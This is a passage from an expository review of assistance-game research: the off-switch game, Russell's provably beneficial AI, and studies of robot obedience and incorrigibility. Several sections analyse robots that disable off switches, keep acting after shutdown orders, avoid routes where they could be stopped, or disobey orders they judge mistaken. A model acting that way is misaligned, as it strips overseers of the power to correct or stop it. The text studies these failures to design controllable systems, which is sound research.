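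They tested both demonstrators on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of rewards and measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true rewards. The dissertation reports that with three points on the map, regret averaged 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after a teaching one. With ten points, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3.

The teacher did best when the robot expected her to be moderately reliable. If the robot expected her to behave randomly, it learned nothing from her path. If it expected her to be perfect, many different rewards would lead to the same path, so she could not show the robot which one was right.

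A reviewer reasonably suspected that the expert did badly because she gave only one demonstration. A single efficient path can't show much about the parts of the map it avoids. Several paths from different starting points might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment didn't test this. Another reviewer objected that the experiment used no real data. The follow-up studies of 2017 also used simulated people.

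### Teachers who make mistakes

The optimal policy pair assumes a human who never errs and who has agreed on a plan with the robot in advance. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced her with a model from cognitive science. Their human is noisily rational and "pedagogic", meaning that she cares about how the robot will interpret her actions. They call the robot "pragmatic" because it interprets her actions as those of someone who knows it is learning, much as a listener infers what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

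In their version, the robot moves first in each turn and the human sees its move. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the reward the team can expect from state s if the robot's belief is b, the players take these actions, and θ is right. The human chooses her action with probability

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)),

where β measures how reliable she is. The robot then uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes's rule.

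The reasoning is circular because the human's action depends on Q, which depends on what the robot will believe next, which depends on what the robot thinks she would have done. Fisac and colleagues find a fixed point, where her choices and the robot's interpretation of them agree, by working backwards one step at a time from the end of the task.

In a simplified example, soup needs tomatoes and no spinach, salad needs both, and the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want either meal. Someone who wants soup chops tomatoes. If the robot expects someone who wants salad to start with either ingredient at random, seeing the person chop tomatoes first raises the probability of soup to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

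But a person who wants salad can see that chopping spinach would show the robot what she wants, while chopping tomatoes would mislead it. If her payoff is the probability the robot then assigns to the right meal, and β is 5, she will chop spinach with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e^(5 × 0.33)), or about 0.97. Once the robot allows for this, tomatoes indicate soup with a probability of 0.97. That makes spinach even more attractive to someone who wants salad, and after a few more rounds this probability settles at 0.993.

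Fisac and colleagues tested their solution in a simulated kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the proportion of meals made correctly. In the middle column, the human acts as if the robot already knew what she wanted, and the robot uses ordinary IRL. In the last column, she is pedagogic and the robot is pragmatic.

| Human's reliability | IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
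|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human is so unreliable that her actions carry hardly any information. At β = 5, it more than doubles the success rate. But the simulated human always behaved as the robot expected, so these figures are for a robot with a correct model of its user. The model also assumes that she knows what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues argue that a person can estimate this from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise.

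### A faster way to solve the game

By 2018 the main practical obstacle was the number of decision rules. Malik and colleagues noticed that a planner doesn't need to search through them. Planning in a POMDP works backwards from the end, so when the planner evaluates a robot plan, that plan already specifies how the robot would respond to each human action. Since the human knows both s and θ, the planner doesn't need to average over any uncertainty on her part and can calculate her best action for each θ.

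A robot plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a follow-up plan σ(aᴴ) for each action the human might take. If V is the value of a plan in a given state for a human with parameter θ, then

V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(σ(aᴴ), s′, θ).

This is Bellman's equation with the human's choice included. The planner now evaluates only the robot's |Aᴿ| actions at each step, so the work per step falls by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. In the cooking task with two recipes, it evaluates 4 actions instead of 64 combinations. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

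With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds to find the best policy, while the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The same change improved approximate methods. One standard approximate solver had found no useful policy for five ingredients after an hour, while the adapted version solved games with up to seven ingredients. These are still toy problems, and Malik and colleagues say they are far from handling the real world.

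The equation also works when the human makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one given its value. This covers the noisily rational human of Fisac and colleagues and many other models of human choice.

Solving larger games showed the researchers what good teaching looks like. In the cooking task, the robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. Waiting would waste time if she were working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, and they can prepare the bread together in the next step. An ordinary IRL robot can fail in this game because its human may begin with an ingredient that both recipes need. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the IRL pair made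 the wrong dish up to half the time, and the CIRL pair never did.

Malik and colleagues also paired robots with humans who behaved in ways the robots hadn't been trained to expect, which Fisac and colleagues had not done. In their recipe task, most of the benefit came from the human's decision to teach, and relatively little from the robot's expecting it. When the human taught, the team made the right recipe in 94 per cent of trials if she never erred and 91 per cent if she was noisy. When she acted as if alone, the figures were 70 and 41 per cent. Three of the four kinds of robot had nearly the same average success rate, about 76 per cent, and one of the three had been trained to expect a perfect human who didn't teach.

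It therefore matters whether real people teach robots without special training. In a pilot study, twelve people each cooked on a screen with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot. Across all the tasks, the CIRL robot's advantage in making the right recipe was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The CIRL robot did clearly better with five recipes, but no differently with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve people preferred the CIRL robot.

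Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. This suggests that people do teach. But ten of the twelve had a technical background, and the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

### What the model assumes

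Both players know the prior P₀. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper found it strange that the human would know a probability distribution over her own preferences, and suggested treating P₀ as the robot's prior alone. That is a natural reading, but a human who wants to teach still needs to know the robot's prior to predict what the robot will conclude from her actions.

The theory doesn't specify where the prior should come from. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a company could estimate one from data about its users, while someone studying worst cases should allow as wide a range of preferences as possible. He was more concerned about features that the robot's set of reward functions leaves out, such as how much people regret the time they spend on a website.

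The model also assumes that θ is fixed and that the human knows it. Hadfield-Menell thought the realism of this assumption depends on what θ stands for. If θ describes what would be good for her in some deep sense, it may well be fixed, but she may not know it, and it could be related to her behaviour in very complicated ways. If θ describes how she feels from day to day, her behaviour is a better guide, but θ will change. He and others later studied a version of the game in which the human, like Cyert and DeGroot's diner, learns her own preferences by trying things.

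Finally, an optimal policy pair requires the human and the robot to coordinate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan. There may also be several equally good plans. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who has a red button and a blue button and wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing the red button for the red object is the obvious code, but pressing it for the blue object works equally well if both players expect it. People often settle on the obvious convention without discussion, and Fisac and colleagues thought robots would need to do the same.

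Two players can also settle on a bad plan. One of the 2016 reviewers had asked why equilibrium was the right standard when a game can have several, and Hadfield-Menell later proved that some equilibria are worse than others. In his example, a human demonstrates a task in a place without lava, and the robot must later decide whether to enter a place with lava. Several routes are equally good for the demonstration. If she picks one at random, the robot learns nothing about whether she likes lava. If the robot ignores which route she picks, she has no reason to pick more carefully. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, but both would gain if they agreed that one of the routes meant "go to the lava".

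The paperclip game also has a bad equilibrium, in which both players treat two staples as a request for 90 paperclips and two paperclips as a request for 90 staples. This code works, and earns only about one point less on average than the natural one. But if the robot uses it and the human doesn't know, a human who values only paperclips will make two of them, receive 90 staples, and score 2 points instead of a possible 92.

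Hadfield-Menell described this to Filan as a tension between how much a human can communicate and how badly things can go wrong. A robot that learns by watching people assumes that they do what they want, which is fairly safe, and people's errors tend to be small when the stakes are high. A human who encodes her preferences in arbitrary signals, or types out her whole reward function on a keyboard, can tell the robot far more. But if the robot decodes the message wrongly, the result can be arbitrarily bad, and in some codes a small mismatch would make the robot minimise the reward it was supposed to maximise.

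## The off-switch game and the case for provably beneficial AI, 2016 to 2022

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In 2015, AI researchers were still arguing about whether a machine would let people switch it off. Some said it would resist only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Others replied that any machine with a goal has a reason to stay switched on. Russell (2017) put this on a workshop slide as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied the question in *The Off-Switch Game*, using an assistance game in which the robot makes a single decision.

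### Three moves and their payoffs

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, compared with nothing happening. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once. It carries out the action without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. She gets U.
- Switch itself off. She gets 0.
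- Wait. It tells her its plan and leaves the decision to her. She gets U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

The robot's payoff is always the same as hers. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets it go ahead when the action is worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) × U], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

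Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose lightning, rather than a person, decides whether the robot stops. Then π is a fixed number p, and waiting is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. A person's decision is useful to the robot only because it depends on U.

### The theorem

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise, so waiting gives her max(U, 0). This is always at least as large as both U and 0, so on average waiting is worth at least as much as either acting or switching off. Δ is therefore never negative.

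Subtracting shows when it is positive. Compared with acting, waiting gains E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm that she prevents. Compared with switching off, it gains E[max(U, 0)], the average benefit that she lets through. The incentive is the smaller of these:

Δ = min(E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)]).

Both terms are positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If it rules out either, one term is zero and so is Δ.

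Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning exactly analogous to the result Good proved about free evidence. The robot learns only whether U is positive or negative from the human's decision, but that is enough for it to choose whether to act.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook describes the result as showing that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. This is slightly too strong. A robot can be uncertain about U but sure that it lies between 5 and 60, in which case it gains nothing by waiting. Outside this game, designers can create the incentive in other ways, such as utility indifference or a fixed objective that rewards shutting down.

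It also doesn't matter why the robot is unsure of U. It may know exactly how much its owner hates noise but not know, as she does, that the hotel is next to a building site. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows its owner's preferences perfectly may still need an off switch, because she may know something about the world that it doesn't.

### Booking a hotel

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, illustrates the theorem with Robbie, a robot assistant that could book an expensic hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie is uncertain whether she will think the hotel is worth the price. It treats every net value between −40 and 60 as equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average. If its only other option were not to book, which is worth 0, it would book and run a 40 per cent risk of making her unhappy.

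Suppose Robbie can also explain its plan and wait. There is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet will approve, and the hotel is then worth between 0 and 60 to her, or 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

and the incentive to defer is 18 − 10 = 8. This is also the average harm she prevents, since there is a 0.4 chance of a hotel that would be worth −20 on average.

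If the range were −60 to 40, Robbie would drop the plan on its own. Waiting would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the incentive would again be 8, but it would come from bookings that Robbie would not otherwise make.

Robbie's incentive to ask shrinks quickly as he becomes more confident. Neth considers a range of −10 to 90, which makes Robbie 90 per cent sure that Harriet will like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive is 0.5. Robbie's worst case is a quarter as bad as before, but the incentive is one-sixteenth as large, because the chance of harm and its average size are both a quarter of what they were. With a range of −1 to 99, the incentive would be 0.005.

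Such a small incentive matters because asking usually has some downside. If an interruption is 1 point worse for Harriet, Robbie should still ask in Russell's example, where asking is worth 17 before the interruption is counted and booking is worth 10. In Neth's version, Robbie should book without asking, because asking is then worth 39.5 and booking 40. Russell thinks this is right. He writes that if Harriet is grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised when Robbie occasionally does things she doesn't like.

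### A robot with no doubts

If the robot is certain of U, the definition of Δ reduces to

Δ = −U × (1 − π(U)) if U is at least 0,
Δ = U × π(U) if U is negative.

When U is positive, the robot would otherwise have acted, so waiting loses U whenever the human mistakenly stops it. When U is negative, the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, so waiting does harm whenever she mistakenly lets it act. Δ therefore can't be positive, and unless U is 0, Δ is zero only if she never makes the wrong choice.

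These two cases appear to be swapped in the preprint of *The Off-Switch Game*. As printed, neither expression could be negative, which would contradict the corollary they support, that a robot certain of U should wait only if the human is rational.

Suppose Robbie is certain that the hotel is worth 10, and Harriet turns down 5 per cent of the hotels she would like. Waiting for her decision is worth 9.5 on average, so Robbie does better to book at once. A conventional machine with a fixed objective likewise does better to act without waiting for approval from anyone who might make a mistake.

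### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and a toddler would be unlikely to understand the problem if something were wrong with the car's driving. They add that this argument is about limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

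Suppose, for illustration, that the car believes there is a 99 per cent chance that driving on is worth 50 and a 1 per cent chance that a fault makes it worth −100. Driving on is then worth 48.5 on average. An adult who could recognise the fault would raise this to 49.5, so the car should let her decide. A toddler who presses the button at random half the time would lower it to 24.25.

Most people are somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them as noisily rational:

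π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β)).

Here β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 she never errs, and her choices become more random as β grows. (In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen experiments, a higher β meant a more reliable human.) If β is 10, Harriet will accept a hotel worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2 per cent of the time.

In Russell's example, this lowers the value of asking from 18 to about 16.5, still well above 10. In Neth's version, it falls from 40.5 to about 39.5, just below the 40 that Robbie expects from booking at once. Asking the same Harriet is therefore worthwhile when Robbie is unsure but not when Robbie is confident.

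If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², there is a formula for this trade-off. For such a distribution and any smooth function f,

E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)],

where f′ is the slope of f. Putting π in place of f and subtracting the value of the better alternative gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her decision depends on U. This gain is larger when the robot is less certain and when her willingness to let it go ahead rises more steeply with U. For the toddler π′ is zero, so the car would only lose by waiting.

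### Too much doubt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make robots as uncertain as possible by simulating a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers. The robot received a noisy signal of what each customer wanted, and the designer could make it trust the signal more or less than was warranted. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but customers did best on average when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation.

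The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Suppose Robbie can propose one of ten hotels and Harriet can only say yes or no. If Robbie gives too little weight to her remark that she likes quiet streets, it will often propose a hotel she turns down, leaving her with no booking.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself. It has a reason to consult the human only while she is the best available source. Robbie might, for example, trust Harriet's old hotel reviews more than an answer she gives in a hurry.

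### Three principles

Russell used the off-switch game as the main example in a wider argument about how to design AI. He set out three principles in the 2017 essay "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" and restated them in *Human Compatible*:

- The machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
- To begin with, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
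- Human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them.

The essay spoke of human "values" where the book speaks of "preferences". In the book, Russell says people often object that no single value system could be right for everyone, and he replies that the machine doesn't need one. A robot in a vegetarian household should predict that its owners won't want meat, but cook meat for the neighbours if they borrow the robot for a dinner party. In "If We Succeed" (2022), Russell defines preferences very broadly, as covering gambles over complete futures. He also defines behaviour broadly, to include commands, requests, doing nothing, and the objects and institutions people have created.

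The principles change what a reward signal means. Russell proposed in 2017 that when a person presses a reward button, as AIXI's teacher does, she only gives the machine evidence about her preferences. A machine that tampers with the button loses information and gains nothing. Making the person easier to please doesn't help the machine either, provided its objective refers to her original preferences.

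*Human Compatible* treats an order as evidence about what a person wants. In one example, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, to fetch coffee, but the station has none. A robot that treats the order as its goal goes to a town two hundred miles away and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup. A better robot would infer that Harriet would like a coffee, other things being equal, and that she thinks she can get one nearby at a reasonable price, and it would tell her when it discovered that she was wrong.

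Russell rejects a simpler proposal from the logician Moshe Vardi, to tell the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. The robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. Russell compares such rules to tax law, which people have tried for thousands of years to write without loopholes. A clever enough taxpayer still finds them, so he would prefer one who wants to pay.

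### Why AI left the objective fixed

Russell traces the standard model to a mistake about whose objectives matter. People count as intelligent if their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. The definition makes sense for people because they are entitled to pursue their own ends, but a machine has only the ends someone put into it. Russell wrote in lecture slides that better AI leads to worse outcomes under the standard model and better outcomes under his own.

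He found it strange that researchers had almost completely neglected uncertainty about rewards, and in 2017 he suggested the averaging argument as one reason. His description is fair to mainstream planning and reinforcement learning, but Koller, Boutilier, Fern and their colleagues had all built systems that represented uncertainty about what a user wanted.

Russell treats the standard model as an extreme special case of his own model, suitable when people can state every relevant objective completely and correctly, as they can for a board game. In other cases, the machine has to keep receiving information about people's preferences while it runs.

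### Three results and their conditions

In "If We Succeed", Russell lists three results about assistance games that bear on the problem of control.

He says first that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. He cites the 2016 assistance-game paper and doesn't spell out the assumptions. The basic argument is that the robot could always stand idle while the human did what she would have done without it. The best pair of policies must do at least as well on average, so the robot does not lower people's average reward if its prior matches the actual distribution of their preferences and an idle robot does them no harm.

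The support of a prior is the set of possibilities to which it gives some probability. If Robbie's prior for the hotel's value to Harriet covers only 5 to 60, Robbie expects no benefit from asking her and may book at once. If the hotel is actually worth −20 to her, she is worse off for having Robbie.

A prior can also be badly biased even when it includes the truth. Suppose Robbie thinks that 95 per cent of customers value the hotel at 40 points and the rest at −40, and that asking reduces the payoff by 3 points. Booking at once seems worth 36 points and asking 35, so Robbie books. If the percentages are actually reversed, its customers lose 36 points on average.

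In 2017, Russell made the stronger claim that in some cases a robot is beneficial whatever the human's actual reward function is. This holds in the off-switch game if Harriet is rational, asking her doesn't reduce her payoff, and Robbie waits for her decision. She then gets max(U, 0), which is never less than the 0 she would have had without Robbie.

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, that the human always makes the right decision, and that the robot loses nothing by waiting for that decision. The robot has a positive incentive to wait only if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. This incentive can remain when the human sometimes errs, but only if the robot is uncertain enough to make up for the errors. Russell's claim that the robot will "in general" defer to human control goes further than the theorem, which covers a single decision. Later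 work also examined what happens when the robot may misread the human's answer.

The last result is that a robot will generally be "minimally invasive", meaning that it helps people without changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know. To be this cautious, the robot needs some reason to think that the world is better left as it is, in addition to being uncertain. If it only thinks that an unfamiliar change is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5, the average is 0 and it has no reason to avoid the change.

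Russell cites a 2019 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, on how a robot can learn something about people's preferences before it sees anyone act, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose a vase has stood in a busy hallway for a year, and the robot initially gives even odds that the owner cares about it. If she does, the vase had a 90 per cent chance of staying intact, and if she doesn't, 30 per cent. Finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, so the robot should go round it.

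This works only if the robot has a reasonable idea of how people could have changed things and what would have happened if they hadn't cared. Otherwise it may conclude that its owner likes a crack in the ceiling that she hasn't got round to repairing.

Russell also says that a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, such as unlocking a door, that give the person more options. The logic resembles Good's proof, since adding options can't make the best available option worse. However, the person must choose well, so a robot shouldn't unlock the medicine cabinet for a toddler.

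### What "provably" covers

Russell describes the "provably beneficial" in his chapter title as "an aspiration rather than a promise". In 2017 he claimed only that, at least in simple cases, some designs are provably beneficial under assumptions that are reasonable "if not strictly true".

He would eventually like to have a theorem much stronger than any of the three results. Given a machine's components, its connections to the world and its learning algorithms, the theorem would establish that the machine's behaviour will very probably be very close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. A machine could leave people no worse off and still fall far short of this standard. The theorem would also have to hold however intelligent the components became.

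Even this theorem would allow some failures. The best possible behaviour in the real world is too hard to compute, so Russell asks only for the best that the machine's resources permit. And unlucky data can always mislead a learning machine. If a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, a machine may reasonably conclude that someone has rigged the table, even if it happened by chance.

A proof applies to the real world only as far as its assumptions hold there. Russell compares these assumptions to the structural engineer's assumption that beams are perfectly rigid. No real beam is, but the assumption is safe if the forces are small enough that a steel beam would barely bend. He thinks assuming that humans are rational is probably much worse than assuming that beams are rigid, and that researchers have very little experience of which assumptions about AI are safe.

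Some failures come from outside the formal model used in a proof. Attackers have recovered passwords from systems that cryptographers had proved secure by listening to the keyboard. Similarly, an AI system that provably cannot rewrite its own code may learn to persuade people to rewrite it.

It is also unclear what it means for a real machine to have the purpose that a theorem assumes. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seems to have the purpose of winning, yet when it calculates that a perfect opponent would beat it, it plays more or less at random instead of setting traps. Russell concludes that arguments beginning "suppose that robot R has purpose P" are useful for intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines. In 2019 he thought researchers were a long way from proving the kind of theorem he wanted about intelligent machines in the real world.

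### Problems Russell left open

Russell wants researchers to remove the assumption of a known objective from search, planning, reinforcement learning and the other branches of AI. They would have to decide how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty and how it will get information about preferences. He expects companies to have a commercial reason to help, because nobody would buy a household robot after another one had cooked the family cat, not understanding its sentimental value.

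Russell argues that a robot designing its own successor has a reason to pass on both its knowledge of Harriet's preferences and its uncertainty about them. If so, an uncertain robot would not choose to build the disobedient software that Soares and colleagues' shutdown proposal failed to prevent. But the successor would be more intelligent than the robot, so the robot would find it hard to predict what its successor will do.

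Most of the other problems concern people. A machine that serves many of them has to compare their preferences, and some people want to harm others or to have more than their neighbours. Preferences also change with experience, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve the Harriet of 2022 or the Harriet of 2035. The machine might also gradually influence her to want things that are easier to provide. Even if researchers solve all this, someone may deliberately build a machine on the old model. Russell is not optimistic about preventing that, because governments and companies have done so badly at stopping malicious software.

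People's actions also don't always reflect what they want. Someone who loses a chess game has usually made a mistake, but a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. Russell thinks machines will need good models of how people actually think, including how they break a large project into smaller tasks.

Finally, the robot's prior may leave out what the human wants. Suppose Robbie is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, but it is worth 12. As evidence accumulates, Robbie will become convinced that it is worth 25. It will then stop asking her and stop letting her switch it off, much like a machine with a fixed and wrong objective. Russell's solution is never to rule out a possible preference in advance, including preferences about features of the world that nobody has thought to list. In 2019 he knew of no working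 robot that could do this.

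## Wrong models of the human and the limits of deference, 2017 to 2022

Robbie stopped deferring because its prior ruled out what Harriet wanted. A robot can also be wrong about how people make decisions, for instance by mistaking a deliberate order for a slip. In 2017, researchers began to work out how much a robot's deference depends on having a sound prior and an accurate model of human decisions.

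### When an obedient robot does worse

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a version of the assistance game in which the robot can ignore the human's orders. At each step, the human orders an action and the robot does whatever it thinks best. The robot learns about her reward function from her orders, some of which may be mistakes. For most of their analysis, Milli and colleagues assume that an action in one step has no effect on the next, so the robot has no reason to experiment.

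They compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her reward function from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate. They measure a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it does as it is told, and its autonomy advantage:

A = E[reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action].

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better than the human's orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

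Suppose Harriet uses an app to order coffee or tea every morning. The drink she prefers is worth 1 more to her than the other, but she is noisily rational and orders it only 73 per cent of the time. The robot starts with even odds on which drink she prefers. Each order multiplies the odds in favour of the drink she ordered by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. After the first order, the robot should bring what she asked for. After seven orders for coffee and three for tea, the odds that she prefers coffee are more than 50 to 1. If she orders tea the next morning, they fall to about 20 to 1, and the robot should bring coffee anyway.

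An obedient robot will keep bringing the wrong drink on 27 per cent of mornings, while the other robot will eventually almost never do so, which gives it an autonomy advantage of about 0.27 a day.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the average of its beliefs about a person's reward function never does worse, in expectation, than an obedient one. Always obeying is best only if the person never makes mistakes. They also prove that as the robot learns, its obedience falls until it follows the person's orders only when they are right. In one example, obedience falls from 100 to 73 per cent. A less reliable person has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are weaker evidence of it.

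### Missing and surplus features

These results assume that the robot's model is correct. Suppose Harriet never orders the wrong drink. She usually prefers coffee, but on 27 per cent of mornings she has a sore throat and wants tea. A robot that cannot represent sore throats will see the same mix of orders as before and again conclude that she is a coffee drinker who makes mistakes. It will bring her coffee when her throat hurts, and she will be 0.27 a day worse off than with an obedient robot.

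In Milli and colleagues' model, the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as price or noise level, and the robot has to learn the weights. They simulated a human who cared about ten features and a robot whose model had too few or too many. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative. When irrelevant features were added, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

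A robot whose model of human preferences has too few features disobeys because it cannot make sense of some orders. Suppose Robbie assumes that Harriet cares only about a hotel's price, and that each extra pound has the same effect on how much she likes it. The best hotel must then be either the cheapest or the most expensive. If she orders a mid-priced hotel because it is quiet, no weight on price can explain her choice, so Robbie will treat even her first order as a mistake and book something else. If Robbie's model also includes noise levels, the mid-priced hotel can be the best choice.

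Adding an irrelevant feature has the opposite effect. If the coffee robot tracks the day of the week, it may explain an unexpected order for tea as a preference for tea on Tuesdays, and bring the tea. It will need more mornings to learn that the day makes no difference.

Obedience also depends on how the robot forms its estimate. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the reward function that makes the human's orders most probable, ignoring any prior. Milli and colleagues prove that when she is noisily rational, this robot will follow her first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of her rewards would do so. (The proof needs a cap on how large the weights can be.)

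The maximum-likelihood robot is also unaffected by a wrong belief about how often Harriet errs. Suppose a Bayesian robot is initially 90 per cent sure that she prefers coffee, and she orders tea. If it assumes she errs 5 per cent of the time, its probability for coffee falls to 0.32 and it brings tea. If it assumes 27 per cent, the probability falls only to 0.77 and it brings coffee. A maximum-likelihood robot brings tea in both cases. The Bayesian robot does best if all its beliefs are right, so a designer who picks the maximum-likelihood robot gives up some performance for protection against one kind of error. The protection is limited because, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, people are not truly noisily rational. Later researchers asked whether a robot can learn a correct model of human error at all.

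Milli and colleagues used the result about first orders to design a test for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot that has all the relevant features should follow almost any order it receives first. The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and calculates what proportion of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the proportion is well below one, the robot probably lacks some features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

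The test would catch Robbie's mistake about hotels, since Robbie could not explain an order for the mid-priced hotel. It would miss the mistake involving sore throats, because an order for either drink is easy to explain on its own.

### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied a more basic fault, a possible programming error in the formula that turns the human's reward parameter θ into a reward. The robot's prior over θ is correct.

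A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot's formula is 2 + 52θ, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It does not allow for an error in its formula, and it believes that the human nearly always gives the best order.

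The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. The other cases can contribute at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45. The average is therefore at most −1.05, and people would be better off without the robot, however well they gave it orders.

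Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has set out on the risky course but before it does any harm. The faulty robot treats her order as evidence about θ but carries on, because its formula scores carrying on higher than shutting down for both values of θ.

The result changes if the programmer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

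The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot reasons from a correct model, so it does not apply to the faulty robot. Like Robbie with the paperclips, the faulty robot gives the truth a probability of zero. If it gave even a 10 per cent probability to the correct sign, a shutdown order would raise that probability to over 90 per cent, and the robot would shut down. Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will use approximations, any of which might contain a mistake.

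Hard-coding has problems too. If the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody is able to order a shutdown, the faulty robot will take it, because the human might otherwise stop it. Carey tried two ways of changing the robot's rewards to prevent this:

- A large reward for shutting down works on the faulty robot, but it makes the working robot shut down as well, so nobody gets any benefit.
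- Utility indifference, Armstrong's method of compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down, works if avoiding the button loses the robot a little reward. It fails if avoiding the button gains it a little, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

Carey also found a gap in the test for missing features. Suppose a robot's software treats two actions, one better and one worse, as the same action. During the trial period, the human keeps choosing the better one and the robot predicts her choice perfectly. The robot passes the test but then performs the worse action every time, so if the better action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

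Carey wanted a shutdown mechanism that depends on as little as possible. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, would watch for shutdown orders and override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's prior and reward function are wrong. Carey thought this was feasible within the CIRL framework, but he did not have a design.

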